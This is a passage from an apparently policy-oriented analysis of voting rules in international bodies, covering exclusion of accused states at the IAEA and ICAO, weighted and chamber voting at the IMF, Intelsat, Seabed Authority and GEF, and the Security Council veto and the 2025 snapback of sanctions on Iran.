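The IAEA Statute gives every Board member one vote, with no exception for a state under investigation, although members with large arrears lose their votes. The Board adopts its own rules of procedure, but they must be consistent with the Statute, so barring an accused state from voting would probably require amending the Statute. Iran had no seat when the Board voted on its case in 2025 and 2026.

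A closer precedent is the Board's March 2022 resolution calling on Russia to stop its actions at Ukrainian nuclear sites. Russia and China voted against it, and it passed 26 to 2, with 5 abstentions. Russia's vote shows that a Board member can vote on a resolution directed at itself, although this resolution was not a finding of noncompliance.

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran, six other states and the European Union let the accused vote but not block. The eight participants sat on a Joint Commission, which took most decisions by consensus. A different procedure applied if inspectors wanted access to a suspect site:

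1. Iran and the IAEA had 14 days from the request to agree on how to resolve the inspectors' concerns.
2. If they failed, the Commission had seven days to advise on what Iran should do, by consensus or by at least five of its eight votes.
3. Iran then had three days to carry out the advice.

Iran's vote counted the same as that of the United States, which respected the equality of the participants. But the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU had five votes between them, enough to prevail even if Russia and China sided with Iran. When the United States left the deal in 2018, the other four no longer had enough votes on their own. A fixed voting threshold chosen for a particular group of states can stop working as intended when one of them leaves.

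### When exclusion works like a no vote

An ICAO Council decision needs a majority of all the Council's members. With 36 members, that meant 19 votes, as ICAO (2025) confirms in its record of a Council election that November. Barring the parties from voting did not lower this number, because they were still members.

| Members excluded | Members left to vote | Share of them needed for 19 votes | Members that can block by withholding support |
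| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 36 | 53% | 18 |
| 1 | 35 | 54% | 17 |
| 2 | 34 | 56% | 16 |
| 6 | 30 | 63% | 12 |
| 10 | 26 | 73% | 8 |
| 17 | 19 | 100% | 1 |
| 18 | 18 | Impossible | None needed |

If the accused has a seat, excluding it has the same effect as letting it vote no, because the accuser needs 19 votes from the other 35 members either way. Exclusion makes a difference only if the accused would have voted yes, which is very unlikely.

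As in the invented ten-member council, taking the accused out of the total as well would lower the requirement, here from 19 votes to 18. On a council of 41 that requires two-thirds of all members, as the OPCW's does, it would lower the requirement from 28 to 27. But on a council of 35, the size of the IAEA Board, a majority is 18 whether or not one member is excluded.

If only votes cast count, excluding the accused state removes a vote against the finding. This changes the result only when the other members favour the finding by exactly one vote. For example, a 15–14 vote would pass without the accused but fail at 15–15 with it. The closest of the IAEA votes on Iran in 2025 and 2026 had a margin of 16, so giving Iran a vote would not have changed the result.

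Excluding the accuser's vote as well can make a finding harder to reach. If the threshold is a majority of all members, excluding both states removes a yes vote without lowering the number required. Under a simple majority of votes cast, the accuser's yes and the accused's no would cancel out, so a council could let both vote. The ICJ Statute allows this kind of balancing by letting a judge who shares one party's nationality sit, while the other party may then choose a judge for the case.

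### The ICAO Council and flight MH17

Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 crashed in eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. Investigators from Australia, Belgium, Malaysia, the Netherlands and Ukraine concluded that a Russian-made surface-to-air missile had brought it down. Australia and the Netherlands held Russia responsible and tried to negotiate. After Russia ended the talks, they filed a complaint at ICAO on 14 March 2022, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands and Australia submit complaint against Russia* (2022).

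ICAO members rarely use this procedure. Alshamsi and Sipos, in *The Legal Concerns of the Settlement Disputes by the Council*, infer from the small number of cases that states do not welcome it. Meduza's *U.N. aviation authority rules Russia responsible for 2014 downing of Malaysia Airlines* (2025) reports that the Council rejected Russia's challenge to its jurisdiction and that Russia left the proceedings in June 2024.

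On 12 May 2025 the Council voted that Russia had failed to meet its obligations under international air law. ICAO (2025) described this as the Council's first decision on the merits of a dispute between members. The breach concerned Article 3 *bis* of the Chicago Convention, which requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. The Council issued its formal decision on 30 June.

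Russia, the accused state, had lost its seat in 2022, and the Netherlands had none. Australia, one of the accusers, had won a Part One seat that year, as FlightGlobal reported, but Article 84 barred it from voting. The complaint therefore needed 19 votes from the other 35 members. If Russia had kept its seat, it would have been barred too, and the complaint would have needed 19 votes from 34 members.

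The Government of the Netherlands' *ICAO Council* (2025) mentions a "large majority" and the UK Government's *MH17* a "clear majority", but both governments supported the outcome. Under the voting rule, at least 19 members must have voted in favour. Neither description shows whether members voted along the usual political lines.

The accusing states asked the Council to order Russia to negotiate over reparation and to supervise the talks. Russia appealed to the ICJ on 18 September 2025. Under Article 86 of the Convention, an appeal suspends a decision of this kind until the court rules.

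Russia mainly argues that the Council had no jurisdiction. Article 89 preserves the "freedom of action" of states affected by war, and Russia says that the Convention therefore does not apply to armed conflict. The Council had reasoned that force does not violate Article 3 *bis* if it complies with the UN Charter, or if it forms part of operations in armed conflict that comply with humanitarian law. By implication, force that meets neither condition can violate the article.

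Pezzano (2026) argues in *Can an Aggressor Invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention* that a state should not be able to escape its obligations by starting a war. He concedes that this principle would be hard to apply here, because no authoritative body has determined that Russia was already the aggressor in eastern Ukraine in 2014. Russia also disputes the standard of proof, the handling of evidence and the attribution of the attack, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL). AP (2025) reported that Russia alleges "fatal procedural violations" as well.

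The appeal gives Russia a hearing before judges who do not represent governments, which a vote on the Council could not provide. This makes it easier to justify excluding an accused state from voting. The drawback is delay, since the decision came more than three years after the complaint and is now suspended.

### Accusers, allies and the definition of a party

In the MH17 case, the exclusion depended on who had filed the complaint. If the Netherlands had filed alone, Australia could have voted. Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine had helped to investigate the crash but were not parties, so Article 84 would not have stopped them from voting if they had Council seats. States with the same grievance can therefore keep their votes by letting only those without a seat bring the case.

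Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom brought a case against Iran over the Ukrainian airliner it shot down near Tehran in 2020. Canada and the United Kingdom had Council seats and gave up their votes by joining the case, while Iran had no seat. The Council rejected Iran's preliminary objection, and Iran appealed to the ICJ in April 2025 (ICJ, 2025). The appeal will continue into 2027 because the ICJ has extended the deadline for the final written reply to 22 March of that year.

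Accusers should arguably be excluded too, since a state that claims compensation has a direct interest in the finding, and it would be odd to remove only the opposing party's vote. But in a security treaty the accuser may be the country under threat, and it should not have to choose between presenting its evidence and voting on it. The problem is smaller when inspectors bring the case, as at the IAEA, because there may be no accusing state. Even then, the governments that sponsor a resolution can be just as committed to the outcome.

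Excluding the accused state also leaves its allies able to vote. All three votes against each of the IAEA's recent resolutions on Iran came from states other than Iran, and all three against the OPCW's 2020 decision on Syria came from states other than Syria. Munir Bey's complaint applies here, because removing the parties does not make the remaining members impartial.

Drafters could try to exclude the accused state's allies as well, but allies are hard to define. A military treaty is easy to identify, but a government may depend just as much on the accused for trade, loans or energy. The same test would have to apply to the accusing side. If the IAEA Board had excluded the four sponsors and the three opponents of the September 2026 referral, it would still have passed, but by 19–0 instead of 23–3, with seven fewer members taking part.

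A broad definition of "party" could also let a complainant exclude its opponents from the vote. Suppose it names 15 unfriendly members of a 36-member council as respondents. Of the other 21 members, 6 vote yes, 5 vote no and 10 abstain. If only votes cast count, those 6 states can find 15 others in breach. Under ICAO's rule the complaint would need 19 of the 21 votes, so the fixed requirement that makes exclusion work like a no vote also protects against this abuse.

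ICAO has received complaints against several states at once before. Qatar brought a case against Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which jointly appealed to the ICJ in 2018, according to the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 14 July 2020* (2020). In October 2023, Russia submitted a much larger complaint against 37 states, including the United States and every EU member, according to the Russian Foreign Ministry (2025). It concerns airspace restrictions and aviation sanctions that followed the 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

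At least six of the 37 respondents had seats on the Council elected in 2022: Austria, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States. With them excluded from the vote, Russia would have needed 19 votes from at most 30 members. Naming so many respondents therefore made it harder for Russia to win and for the Council to decide anything. *Moscow's Diplomatic Moves in Montreal*, an article on the case, suggests that Russia was probably seeking concessions on the sanctions. It considers several changes to the voting procedure but recommends keeping it as it is.

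That is reasonable as a defence against mass complaints, but it can also block a justified one. If 18 members of a 36-seat council broke the treaty together and were all accused in a single case, the other 18 could not find any of them in breach, even unanimously. Enlargement to 40 seats raises the majority from 19 to 21, so the same problem would arise with 20 respondents.

Lowering the required number of votes as members are excluded would solve this but make the exclusion rule easier to abuse. Sending the case to an independent tribunal when too few members can vote (for example, fewer than two-thirds) would be safer. The treaty would also have to specify who decides which states are parties to the dispute, since a majority that controls that decision could exclude its opponents before the vote on the breach.

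## Weighted votes and majorities counted by group

A designated seat on the IAEA Board gives an advanced nuclear state permanent representation but only one vote. Treaties can give such states more influence through weighted voting, which gives them more votes than other members, or through counting votes by group. Under the second method, one category of members, such as the largest investors, can defeat a decision that the rest of the council supports. Either method can create a veto even if the treaty does not explicitly provide for one.

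### The IMF's 85 per cent majority

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial difficulty, assigns each member a quota that determines how much it pays in and most of its votes. Under an amendment published by the Parliament of Australia, members share 5.502 per cent of the total vote equally and get the rest in proportion to their quotas. The equal share slightly favours small economies. In 2026 the United States held 17.42 per cent of the quotas but 16.49 per cent of the votes, according to Ethiopian Business Review's *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November* (2026).

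Any change in IMF quotas requires 85 per cent of the total voting power, under the treaty text in the Government of Canada's *Bretton Woods and Related Agreements Act* (1985). A member has a veto if its share of the votes is greater than 1 − T, where T is the threshold. Here that means more than 15 per cent, and only the United States has that large a share. An article from the Hong Kong news site HK01, *世行行長美國定、IMF總裁歐洲定 布雷頓森林體系裡中國拿到什麼* (2026), gives Japan 6.14 per cent of the votes, China 6.08 and Germany 5.31. Their combined 17.53 per cent means these three could also block a change together.

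The original treaty required only a four-fifths majority to change quotas. The United States had about 31 per cent of the quotas listed in the *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund* (1944), so it would have had a veto under that rule too. Its present share would not be enough to block a change under the four-fifths rule, but it still has a veto because members raised the threshold.

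The IMF uses a lower threshold for some penalties. Under Article XXVI, the Fund can bar a member that breaks its obligations from borrowing. If the member persists, members with 70 per cent of the total voting power can suspend its voting rights. To block its own suspension, the United States would need allies with more than 13.5 per cent of the votes. But expulsion requires 85 per cent, so the United States can block any member's expulsion, including its own. A treaty with weighted votes can therefore allow the other members to penalise the largest member against its will, but only if the threshold is no higher than their combined votes.

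### What a larger vote buys

A state with twice as many votes does not necessarily have twice as much influence. The Banzhaf index measures influence by how often a member's vote is decisive. It is named after John Banzhaf, an American lawyer who used this kind of count in 1965 to criticise weighted voting in local government.

Suppose a council has four members, A, B, C and D, with 40, 30, 15 and 15 votes, and a motion needs 51. The table lists every coalition that can pass a motion. A member is decisive if the coalition would fall below 51 without it.

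| Coalition | Votes | Decisive members |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, B | 70 | A, B |
| A, C | 55 | A, C |
| A, D | 55 | A, D |
| B, C, D | 60 | B, C, D |
| A, B, C | 85 | A |
| A, B, D | 85 | A |
| A, C, D | 70 | A |
| A, B, C, D | 100 | None |

A is decisive six times and the others twice each, for a total of twelve. The index divides each member's count by that total, so A has 50 per cent of the power and B, C and D have 16.7 per cent each. B has twice as many votes as C but no more influence, because A needs only one partner, which can be any of the three.

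The result depends heavily on the threshold.

| Votes needed | A (40) | B (30) | C (15) | D (15) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 51 | 50% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 67 | 50% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| 85 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

With a threshold of 67, B's extra votes do matter, but A also gains a veto, since the other three have only 60 votes between them. If A broke the treaty, the others could find it in breach under the 51-vote rule but not under the 67-vote rule. At a threshold of 85, both A and B have a veto and their power is equal, although A has ten more votes.

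The index treats every coalition as equally likely, which is its main weakness as a guide to treaty councils. If rivals B and C never vote together, B, C and D cannot combine against A. A then belongs to every coalition that can pass a motion, even under the 51-vote rule. Drafters should therefore test proposed weights against likely alliances as well as calculating the index.

### Intelsat's limits on its largest member

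Intelsat ran an international satellite network until it became a private company in 2001, and some proposals for AI bodies copy its rules. Its Board of Governors weighted votes by investment. The treaty text in *Article IX*, published by the Japanese space agency JAXA, ties each Governor's vote to the part of the investment share based on satellite use for international and some domestic telecommunications.

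States or their telecommunications bodies joined as "signatories". A signatory with a large enough investment had its own seat on the Board, and those with smaller investments could combine them to get one. Up to five more seats went to regional groups of at least five signatories, however little they had invested. Each year the signatories adjusted the minimum investment to keep the Board at about twenty Governors, not counting the regional seats.

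No Governor could cast more than 40 per cent of the total vote, and the other Governors shared any excess equally. If the Board could not agree unanimously, a decision of substance could pass in either of two ways:

- at least four Governors with two-thirds of the weighted vote supported it;
- all but three of the Governors supported it, whatever their weights.

If the largest member of a Board of twenty held 40 per cent of the weighted vote, it could prevent a two-thirds majority alone, because the others would hold only 60 per cent. But 17 of the other 19 Governors could still pass the decision by number, so the largest member would need three allies to block it. It would also need at least three partners to pass a decision by weight. Small investors, however numerous, could not block a decision supported by four or more Governors with two-thirds of the weighted vote.

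The 40 per cent cap mattered less than the second way of passing a decision. Because 40 per cent is more than one-third, the largest member would have kept a veto under the two-thirds rule alone.

### Chambers at the Seabed Authority

The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national jurisdiction. Its Council gives every member one vote but also counts some of those votes by group. The *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI of UNCLOS* sets out this arrangement and prevails over the Law of the Sea Convention if the two conflict.

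| Group | Seats | Chamber |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Major consumers or importers of the minerals | 4 | Consumers |
| Largest investors in seabed mining | 4 | Investors |
| Major exporters of the same minerals from land | 4 | Exporters |
| Developing states with special interests, such as island or landlocked states | 6 | Developing states |
| States elected to balance the regions | 18 | Developing states only |

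Developed states in the last group belong to no chamber. The Council first seeks consensus. If it cannot reach consensus, most substantive decisions need two-thirds of the members present and voting, and a majority in any chamber can block them.

When all 36 members vote, blocking a motion normally takes 13 votes. Three members of a four-member chamber can also block it, so a motion can fail by 33 votes to 3. The resolutions on Iran and Syria also faced three opponents each. If those opponents had formed a majority of one chamber, none of the resolutions would have passed under this rule. The chamber of developing states gains much less protection, because if it has 20 members, 11 of them must oppose a motion to block it.

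A chamber can also stop the Council from rejecting a recommendation. When the Authority's technical commission recommends a mining plan, the Council must approve it unless two-thirds of those voting, including a majority in every chamber, vote to reject it. Two members of a four-seat chamber can therefore save a plan that the other 34 want to reject. The plan also goes ahead if the Council does not act within the time allowed, normally 60 days. These rules strongly protect mining states, but they would be dangerous in a body that approves hazardous activities on incomplete evidence.

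The consumers' group reserves a seat for the state that had the largest economy when the Convention entered into force in 1994. That state, the United States, has never joined. If it did, it would have one of the chamber's four votes and would need two allies to block a decision. *1994 Agreement does not give U.S. a true veto*, an entry on a website about the Convention, makes the same point about the Council's ordinary decisions, but notes that rules on exploration and mining require consensus, so any member can block them.

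Consensus has caused more visible problems than the chambers have. In 2021 Nauru, which sponsors a mining company, invoked a clause that gave the Council two years to finish its mining regulations. The Council missed the deadline in July 2023. The foreword to the International Seabed Authority's *Unofficial Consolidation of Part XI of the Convention and the Implementation Agreement* (2025) still described adopting the regulations as part of the Authority's unfinished mandate.

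In April 2025 the American government began to speed up permits for seabed mining under its own law, including in international waters. The United States had still not joined, even though it had been guaranteed a seat for three decades. The guarantee is based on the size of economies in 1994, so the seat would still belong to the United States if China's economy overtook America's.

### Two majorities at once

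The Global Environment Facility (GEF), which finances environmental projects in developing countries, requires two majorities when its Council cannot reach consensus. The states supporting a decision must make up 60 per cent of the participating states and have provided 60 per cent of the contributions. A few large donors can therefore block a decision, as can a large number of poor states, but neither group can impose one.

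According to the Global Environment Facility's *GEF Rules of Procedure* (2024), the Council has 16 members from developing countries, 14 from developed countries and two from central and eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. Each member usually represents several states. In a formal vote, members' votes count for the states and contributions they represent, so the distribution of seats does not decide the outcome.

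A second majority can cancel the effect of weights. If the invented council required 60 per cent of the votes and 60 per cent of the members, a motion would need three of the four states. Any three have at least 60 votes, so each state, whether it has 40 votes or 15, would have 25 per cent of the power on the Banzhaf index.

The GEF's weights also adjust slowly because they include past contributions. Suppose one donor has given 100 million dollars a year for thirty years and continues to do so. A new donor that gives 200 million a year would need thirty years to match its total. Counting past contributions rewards long commitment, but it can give too little weight to the donors who currently provide most of the money.

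*GEF Governance*, by the GEF Independent Evaluation Office, compared the GEF with seventeen other organisations and judged its governance adequate for most of its tasks, despite some limitations. Changing the formula would be difficult. The draft decision in Global Environment Facility (2023) shows members approving amendments to the founding instrument by consensus, so a state that benefits from the present formula could object.

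The enforcement branch of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, judged whether developed states complied with their emissions obligations. Its ten members served as individuals. If they could not reach consensus, a decision needed three-quarters of those voting, plus a majority of the members from developed states and a majority of those from developing states. "Developed" here included the former communist countries of Europe that had emissions targets.

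If all ten members vote, a three-quarters majority requires eight votes. Suppose four members are from developed states and six are from developing states. Two opponents can block a decision only if both belong to the group of four, because two votes out of four are not a majority, whereas four out of six are. The rule therefore gave extra protection to developed states, which were the ones the branch could penalise.

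The branch could still reach findings under this rule. In April 2008 it found that Greece's system for estimating its emissions did not meet the treaty's requirements, and suspended Greece's right to trade emissions. Members may have found it easier to judge the evidence because they served as individuals, although governments had nominated them.

### Holders who refuse to be reweighted

Weighted votes lose their justification if they no longer match the capacity they are meant to represent. HK01 compares China's 6.08 per cent of IMF votes with its estimated 16.9 per cent of world output. The Business Times' *China’s funding of development institutions up sharply* reports that China's share at the World Bank, around 6 per cent, is less than half of what the formula suggests. Western officials have resisted giving China a larger share, arguing that members do not agree on a realignment and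 that China lacks transparency.

In December 2023 IMF members approved a 50 per cent increase in quotas. Every member's quota would rise in the same proportion, so voting shares would stay the same (Central Banking, *IMF members approve 50% increase in quotas*). The increase cannot take effect until members with 85 per cent of the quotas consent in writing (IMF, 2025). The United States has more than 15 per cent, so its consent is required, and its government needs approval from Congress to give it. In May 2026 the Fund's Executive Board extended the deadline for consent by another six months, to 15 November (IMF, *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas*, 2026).

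The next review of IMF quotas cannot conclude until Congress acts on the last one, according to *Spring Meetings 2026 wrap up* (2026) by the Bretton Woods Project, a group that monitors the IMF and the World Bank. It also quotes a report that the World Bank's latest shareholding review had ended without a realignment.

A large member can delay a reform without opposing it. IMF members adopted a governance reform in December 2010 that took effect only in January 2016. The Congressional Research Service's *IMF Reforms* (2015) found that the United States would keep its veto and see its share of the votes fall only slightly, but other members still had to wait for Congress to approve the reform.

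The IMF treaty also protects each member by barring any change to its quota without its consent. The other members can reduce its share only by increasing their own quotas. If a state holds 20 of 100 units and refuses a cut, the others must increase their total from 80 to 180 to reduce its share to 10 per cent. That requires a great deal of money, as well as the 85 per cent majority.

IMF (2026) sets out principles for future quota reforms, which the IMF's Executive Board considered in April 2026. Under these principles, quotas should "better reflect members' relative positions in the world economy", but reviews should avoid "excessive change" in any member's share. These aims conflict when a share is far out of date. If each five-yearly review raised China's share by one percentage point, the share would take thirty years to rise from 6 to 12 per cent. Members also disagree about whether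 the present quota formula, adopted in 2008, still meets its own standards, and they have agreed to develop a new one.

Reweighting votes can create new vetoes. If China's voting share matched its share of world output, it would pass 15 per cent and could block the same decisions as the United States. Chatham House's *The IMF must keep pace with a changing world economy* (2025) suggests giving China and some other emerging economies more weight without conceding new vetoes. That is probably easier to negotiate, but it would keep China's voting share below its share of output as long as the threshold stays at 85 per cent. Lowering the threshold would require a treaty amendment, which the United States can also block.

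Intelsat avoided much of this by recalculating shares from recorded use, so a signatory whose use declined could not keep its old vote by refusing to approve a new one. A larger share also required a larger investment, which discouraged members from exaggerating their importance. Drafters can copy the automatic adjustment where capacity is measurable, but they would have to set the threshold with future shares in mind, because a state whose share grows past 1 − T gains a veto without anyone voting for it.

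## From finding to enforcement: the Security Council veto

A treaty's drafters can choose how its council votes, but they cannot change the voting rule of the UN Security Council, where findings of noncompliance often end up. The IAEA can only take away the benefits it provides, whereas the Security Council can order all UN members, including those that never joined the treaty, to cut trade with a state or freeze its assets. Any of the five permanent members can veto such an order. Governments have tried to restrain the veto and to write rules that avoid it, and Iran's case in 2025 and 2026 tested both approaches.

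### How the Security Council votes

Article 27 of the UN Charter requires nine yes votes from the fifteen members for any decision. On questions of substance, a single no vote from a permanent member defeats the proposal. By long practice, an abstention does not, although the Charter requires the permanent members' "concurring votes". Even without a veto, any seven members can defeat a proposal by withholding their support.

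Four votes on Iran in 2026 illustrate the possible outcomes. The two March vote counts come from the *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* by Security Council Report, a research organisation that follows the Council.

| Proposal | Yes | No | Abstained | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Condemn Iran's attacks on its neighbours (March) | 13 | None | China, Russia | Passed |
| Russian call for all sides to stop fighting (March) | 4 | Latvia, United States | 9 members | Failed, too few yes votes |
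| Extend a panel monitoring sanctions on Iran (17 September) | 11 | China, Russia | Pakistan, Somalia | Vetoed |
| Hold a meeting on Iran (27 October) | 11 | China, Russia | Pakistan, Somalia | Passed |

Each of the fifteen members voted the same way in October as in September, but the results were opposite. The October meeting went ahead because adopting an agenda is a procedural decision, which no member can veto. The Iranian newspaper Kayhan, though hostile to the meeting, also described the vote as procedural.

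Members can also disagree about which questions are procedural. At the San Francisco conference of 1945, the powers that sponsored the Charter declared that a permanent member could veto the decision on whether a question is procedural. A permanent member could therefore block a proposal's classification as procedural and then veto the proposal, a tactic diplomats call the double veto. It has fallen out of use, and it would not keep an item off the agenda, because members accept that the agenda is procedural. In July 2026 Russia, a permanent member, asked for a procedural vote on whether to hold a briefing on Iran, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Non-proliferation*. Nine votes are therefore enough to make the Council discuss a finding, but not to make it act on one if a permanent member objects.

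### What earlier referrals led to

All five permanent members of the Security Council hold designated seats on the IAEA Board, so they have usually taken a position on a case before it reaches the Council.

| Referral by the IAEA Board | How Russia and China voted on the Board | What the Security Council did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| North Korea, 1993 | Russia yes, China no | Called on it to comply, without sanctions |
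| North Korea, 2003 | China yes, Russia abstained | Adopted no resolution that year |
| Iran, 2006 | Both yes | Imposed sanctions within eleven months |
| Syria, 2011 | Both no | Took no action |
| Iran, 2026 | Both no | Held a meeting in October |

In May 1993 the Council adopted resolution 825, which asked North Korea to reconsider leaving the NPT and to honour its safeguards agreement. China abstained. The Council did not impose sanctions on North Korea until October 2006, five days after the country announced its first nuclear test and more than thirteen years after the first referral.

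Iran's case moved much faster. According to the Arms Control Association, the Council first ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and cooperate with inspectors, then adopted a series of sanctions resolutions when Iran did not comply. Russia and China voted for the first sanctions, in resolution 1737 of December 2006, after bargaining narrowed them.

The Syrian referral concerned a building that Israel had bombed in 2007 and that the IAEA thought was very likely a nuclear reactor. Council members discussed it in July 2011 but adopted nothing.

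Strong support on the Board was not enough alone to produce sanctions. The 2003 referral of North Korea passed with no votes against and had more support than the 2006 referral of Iran, yet only the Iranian case led directly to sanctions. Russian and Chinese consent explains the difference better than Board support does, although China's vote in 2003 shows that a government can support a referral and still oppose penalties. Sanctions over chemical weapons also depend on that consent. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions on people and organisations linked to chemical attacks in Syria, more than three years before the OPCW's Executive Council acted on the attacks at Ltamenah.

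### The snapback rule

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal tried to deal with the veto in advance. The Security Council endorsed the deal in resolution 2231, which lifted the earlier UN sanctions on Iran but included a procedure, called snapback, for restoring them:

1. A state taking part in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes to be "significant non-performance".
2. The Council has 30 days to vote on keeping the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes a resolution within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
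3. If the Council has not adopted the resolution when the 30 days end, the old sanctions return.

Under the usual procedure, Iran's supporters could have vetoed a proposal to impose sanctions. Under the snapback, the Council voted instead on whether to keep sanctions lifted. Iran's supporters needed nine votes and no veto, so a single permanent member could restore the sanctions by voting no.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom began the process on 28 August 2025. Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025) describes their letter, in which they cited a stockpile of more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over forty times the deal's limit. They offered to extend the deal if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States.

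The threat had some effect. In early September Iran and the IAEA agreed on how to resume cooperation. But the agreement set no deadlines, and Iran could not show that it was complying before the 30 days ended, so the three governments went ahead.

On 19 September the Council rejected a resolution to continue sanctions relief for Iran, with 4 votes in favour, 9 against and 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A week later China and Russia proposed extending resolution 2231 by six months, but their proposal failed by the same vote. The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time.

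If the three European governments had instead needed a resolution to impose the sanctions, and members had taken the same positions, the vote would have been 9 to 4 in favour. Nine votes are enough to pass a resolution, but Russia and China would have vetoed it. The snapback reversed that result. It also made the majority's opinion almost irrelevant, because the sanctions would have returned even if fourteen members had voted to keep them lifted and only the United Kingdom had voted no. The procedure also skipped the IAEA Board, which had found Iran in noncompliance that June but would not refer it for another year.

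As a party to the deal, Germany could start the snapback by itself, but it has no veto, so it still depended on the permanent members. Unless one of them vetoed the proposal to continue sanctions relief, the proposal would have failed only if it received fewer than nine votes.

### The dispute over whether the snapback was valid

China, Iran and Russia rejected the European notification as "null and void" in a joint letter of 2 September 2025. They argued that the three European governments had lost the right to use the procedure by siding with the United States after it left the deal in 2018, by keeping some of their own sanctions on Iran, and by failing to try the deal's other remedies first. The British delegate replied that the resolution required only a notification from a participant that believed there was significant non-performance.

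The British reading fits the wording of resolution 2231 better, since the trigger depends on what the notifying state believes. But the objection has some merit. A state that has broken an agreement may have a weaker claim to its remedies, and the Europeans had themselves refused to recognise an American attempt to use the snapback in August 2020, arguing that the United States was no longer a participant. The resolution named no court or official to decide whether a notification was valid, so each government decided for itself.

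The disagreement grew when resolution 2231 reached its expiry date, 18 October 2025. Russia and China argue that the whole resolution has lapsed and that the Council has finished with Iran's nuclear programme. Russia's delegate had said in September, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback" (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*). France, the United Kingdom, the United States and most other members think that only the paragraphs suspending the sanctions have expired. The UN's summary of a March 2026 meeting, *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions*, treats the sanctions as restored, but a press release cannot settle the question.

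### From the referral to the veto

The Council had restored the sanctions without a vote in favour of them, but administering them required further decisions. A committee of all fifteen Council members oversees the sanctions and agrees on its reports by consensus. China and Russia deny that the committee still exists, so they have blocked its reports, and members have not appointed a chair. By 10 September 2026 the committee had not met in the year since its revival, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*.

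The deadlock also affected other countries' cases, because members normally agree on the chairs of all the Council's committees together. The dispute over the Iran committee prevented agreement on the other chairs for 2026. Pakistan suggested separating the Iran committee from the rest.

Supporters of the sanctions could still arrange meetings. When the United States held the Council's presidency in March 2026, China and Russia blocked the monthly programme because it included a briefing on the committee. The United States called the meeting anyway, Russia asked for a vote on the agenda, and the Council adopted it by 11 to 2, with 2 abstentions. The count was the same in June, according to the United Nations' *10168th Meeting (PM)*, and in July.

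The IAEA Board's referral of 9 September added little to the Council's options. Governments that accepted the snapback thought the sanctions already applied, while Russia and China could veto any new ones. Russia's ambassador said the next day that Moscow would not allow sanctions to return "under any circumstances", The National reported. A week later, Russia and China vetoed a US proposal to extend the monitoring panel. Euronews' *UN Security Council fails to adopt US-backed Iran sanctions resolution* (2026) identified the two abstainers as Pakistan and Somalia. Somalia had voted against sanctions relief a year earlier, so its abstention was a move away from the Western position, but it did not affect the result.

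The veto did not lift the sanctions. The British ambassador said they remained binding on every UN member, according to The National. In practice, governments that accept the snapback apply the sanctions and those that reject it might not, while the Council's committee cannot do its work. The WTO's reverse consensus had a similar weakness in the appointment of appeal judges.

On 27 October the Council discussed the referral. The IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, told members that Iran had still not given inspectors the information and access they needed to verify its declared nuclear material, including 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026) reported that the Bushehr power plant was the only exception. According to NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access*, Iran's ambassador accused the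 Council of a double standard for criticising his country while staying silent about American and Israeli strikes on it.

Iran has not changed its legal position since then. In a letter of 2 December, it objected to another report by the UN Secretary-General on resolution 2231 and argued that he had no mandate to write one, according to Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231*.

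### Attempts to restrain the veto

In 2015, France and Mexico launched a political declaration that asks the permanent members to agree voluntarily and collectively not to use the veto in cases of mass atrocities. More than 100 states support it, but France is the only permanent member among them. The declaration does not cover nonproliferation, because a secret weapons programme may threaten many lives but is not itself a mass atrocity.

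The Accountability, Coherence and Transparency (ACT) group, made up of small and medium-sized states, published a code of conduct the same year. Signatories promise "not to vote against a credible draft resolution" intended to prevent or end genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. The promise applies to any state that serves on the Security Council, including elected members. More than 120 states have signed, among them France and the United Kingdom.

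The code would not have applied to the votes on Iran's uranium. It could apply to chemical attacks, because using chemical weapons is a war crime. But the states that vetoed the 2017 sanctions on Syria have not signed it. A signatory can also avoid its commitment by deciding that a draft is not "credible".

Neither text has had much visible effect on the use of the veto. France and the United Kingdom had not cast one since 1989, so their later restraint does not show that the code or the declaration changed their behaviour. China, Russia and the United States have continued to use theirs, including in cases involving alleged war crimes. The two initiatives may have made some vetoes more embarrassing, but governments leave no public record of vetoes they considered and decided against.

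General Assembly resolution 76/262 requires the Assembly to debate every Security Council veto within ten working days, including vetoes on nonproliferation matters. Liechtenstein led the effort, and the Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote in April 2022. More than 80 states had sponsored it, including France, the United Kingdom and the United States. The first debate under the resolution concerned North Korea, after China and Russia vetoed new sanctions in May 2022.

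The Assembly debated the Iran veto on 1 October 2026, the last day allowed. China's delegate said his country had voted to "uphold a correct sense of right and wrong" and blamed the United States for the deadlock, saying it had left the nuclear deal and struck Iran twice during negotiations. A European Union representative replied that no state should prevent the Council from functioning. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) reported that the president of the Assembly would send the Council a summary.

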